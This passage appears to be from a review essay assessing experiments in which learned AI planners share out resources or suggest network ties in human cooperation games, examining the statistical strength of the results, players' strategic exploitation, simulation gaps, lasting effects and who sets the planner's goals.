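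In the second experiment, with 40 groups per condition, groups earned more under this readable rule and under the learned planner than under the proportional rule. Earnings did not differ clearly between the readable rule and the planner. Earnings were more equal under the readable rule. The researchers then trained a second planner on data from 990 games and compared it with the readable rule, using 80 groups for each. Groups earned more in total under the new planner, but a group with it would out-earn a group with the readable rule only about 61% of the time. Earnings were again more equal under the readable rule.

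Players clearly preferred the readable rule. They rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging people to contribute, and they were more willing to play with it again. But the researchers explained how this rule adjusted its offers to the size of the pool, while they deliberately told people with the learned planner only that it aimed to make all players as much money as possible. The ratings may therefore reflect the explanation as much as the offers. The researchers could test this by having some groups play under the readable rule with an equally vague description.

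### How many independent results there are

If the correlation within groups were 0.3, the 208 people in the learned planner's 13 groups would provide about as much information as 38 independent people. McKee and colleagues accounted for correlation within groups by including groups in their statistical models. Koster and colleagues did so by comparing whole groups, which gave 40 results per condition from 160 people in their first experiment.

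The 35-point gap between the learned planner and the fixed network is convincing even with so few groups. The 16-point gap between the learned planner and the isolating rule would be weaker evidence by itself, but the simple version of the conciliatory strategy also beat isolation, in 14 new groups.

A weakness of the link experiment is the order of recruitment. The researchers fitted their simulated players to data from the three comparison conditions, so people in those conditions must have played before the planner finished training. The groups with the planner came later and may have differed in other ways. Koster and colleagues avoided this problem in their first experiment by assigning the rules and the planner at random during the same period.

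Dropouts could also affect the comparison of allocation rules. Koster and colleagues left out every game in which someone dropped out, about 10% of the total. Under the proportional rule, people who returned nothing could only watch the rest of the game, so they may have been more likely to leave. The paper does not give dropout rates for each rule.

### People who know the rule

A planner trained in simulation can exploit any mistake in how the players are simulated. McKee and colleagues' simulated players responded only to their neighbours and to single recommendations, so the simulation left out people who might notice that the planner treated defectors gently and take advantage of it. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from both teams and others, acknowledges that learned planners have no guarantee against strategic behaviour. People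 who know that their games will serve as training data might even play differently to influence the next planner.

In the pool game, a player who knew that exclusions were short could profit by keeping everything they received, as long as the others kept refilling the pool. When four people keep the pool full, each receives 50 units per round and keeps about 14. Someone who keeps all 50 gains an extra 36, as much as a player normally keeps in about two and a half rounds. If the planner then excludes them for two rounds before offering 50 again, they have earned 50 in three rounds instead of 43. With a three-round exclusion, they have earned 50 in four rounds instead of 57.

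Koster and colleagues provide some evidence against this worry. In the second experiment, participants read a description of the readable rule, and the results still matched the predictions from simulated players that had never encountered it. In a fourth experiment, people could learn from experience, as 40 groups played three games in a row under the second planner and 40 did so under the proportional rule. The planner's advantage grew from about a 64% chance that a group with the planner would out-earn a group with the proportional rule in the first game to about 89% in the third.

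These participants still knew only the planner's aim, and the description of the readable rule left out how full the pool had to be before offers became equal. A stricter test would give people the exact formula, let them practise against it, and pay them for finding ways to exploit it.

In an extra condition, Shirado and Christakis told people which neighbours were programs and which suggestions came from them, and the isolating strategy still worked. That is encouraging for planners, because people cooperated less with S++ when they knew it was a machine. But the result does not show whether the strategy would still work if people also knew what it was.

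Tacchetti and colleagues also note that researchers need a good model of people to train a planner, but people may behave differently under the new planner than they did in the games that produced the model. A model that imitates past play can also miss sudden changes, such as when enough people own telephones that nearly everyone else wants one. The usual remedy is to repeat the cycle of play, modelling and training, as Koster and colleagues did with their second planner. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) extended this approach by starting with random rules, asking people which of two versions they preferred, and retraining the planner to win such comparisons. Tacchetti and colleagues report that after about seven cycles, people preferred the planner to strong rules designed by researchers.

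An earlier experiment shows why the simulated players need to resemble people. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) gave one player 10 coins per round and three others between 2 and 10. The players could contribute coins to a fund, which grew by 60% before a planner shared it out. The researchers trained one planner with imitations of people and another with simulated players that maximised their own earnings. Of 736 people who tried both, 57.2% preferred the planner trained with imitations. The other planner paid so little to the player with 10 coins that this player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less. When all four players received the same number of coins, people showed no clear preference.

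Some newer planners have been tested only in simulation. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, combine the two DeepMind games by having a planner divide many overlapping pools in a network. Cooperation rose to nearly 100%, compared with about 50% under proportional sharing and almost none under equal sharing. The researchers also condensed the learned policy into simpler rules. The simulated players follow a standard formula from evolutionary game theory that is not based on human data, so the results are only a hypothesis about how people would behave.

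### Changed circumstances and changed attitudes

In the pool game, a planner can raise total contributions without making anyone more generous. Suppose one person always returns 80% of what they receive and another always returns 20%. If each receives 50 units, they return 50 in total. If the first receives 80 and the second 20, they return 68. Koster and colleagues list giving more to people who tend to replenish the pool as one reason for their planner's success, so this probably explains part of the gain.

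The cooperation rate in the link game counts every player equally, so that explanation does not apply. People did choose differently, but they were also in different situations. Shirado and Christakis found that people were more likely to cooperate when they had fewer neighbours and when more of those neighbours cooperated. The planner gave defectors fewer and more cooperative neighbours, so a person could switch from defecting to cooperating without any change in attitude.

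Neither team tested what happens when the planner stops. The closest evidence comes from *Nudging cooperation among agents in an experimental social network* (Jensen, Busch and colleagues, 2023), which did not use RL. Students in groups of 25 had to pay both to ask each other for information and to answer requests. In two of the four sessions, stars on the screen marked six people as suggested contacts, but only for the first five rounds. Afterwards, 44% of requests in one session and 53% in the other still went to the suggested people, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Average profits by round 51 were almost twice as high as in the sessions without suggestions.

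Early suggestions can apparently shape a network long after they end. With only two sessions per condition, though, the difference in profits could easily be due to chance differences between groups. Lasting contacts also don't show that people stay generous. To test whether they do, researchers could switch off the planner halfway through a game, or have people finish with a single round among strangers. If those who had played under the learned planner still cooperated more than people from fixed networks, the planner would have had a lasting effect on their willingness to cooperate.

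### Who chooses the planner's goal

In both DeepMind experiments, the researchers chose the goal, and other reasonable goals would have led to different planners. Koster and colleagues rewarded total earnings, so a game in which one person earned 1,000 units and three earned nothing counted the same as one in which everybody earned 250. The 2024 preprint reports simulations that added a penalty for inequality to the reward. As the penalty grew, earnings became more equal but the total fell. People, rather than the algorithm, have to decide how much total income a group should give up for equality.

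In the 2022 experiment, each group of four players tried two ways of sharing the fund and voted for the one they wanted to use again. The planner's reward in training was the votes of simulated players. With real people, the planner won 66.2% of votes against equal sharing and 60.8% against returning to each person what their own contribution had earned. It also won 62.4% of votes against people who had trained for about an hour to win votes as planners.

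The planner's strongest rival was a rule that paid people according to the share of their coins they had contributed, so a player who gave 2 coins out of 2 counted as more generous than one who gave 5 out of 10. The planner won 54.5% of votes against this rule overall. When the starting amounts were most unequal, it won 47.4%, which was not reliably different from an even split.

A majority vote can favour the many at the expense of the few, and in these games three of the four players were usually poorer than the fourth. Koster and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this danger and suggest building protection for minorities into the planner's reward, much as laws protect minorities in a democracy. Researchers also still choose who votes and how to combine the votes. In these experiments, the voters were online workers in the United Kingdom and the United States. Koster and colleagues say they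 are proposing a way to develop policies for elected representatives to adopt or reject, and that their results do not support government by AI.

Players in McKee and colleagues' study could reject any of the planner's recommendations, whereas players in the pool game had to accept whatever their planner offered. McKee and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps also be able to leave the planner's influence altogether. They ask who should direct and fund such systems, and want the communities affected to be able to steer or resist them.

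The voters in the 2022 experiment did not know whether a person or a machine had divided their money. Koster and colleagues say people might have preferred the human planners if they had known, and leave the question to future studies.
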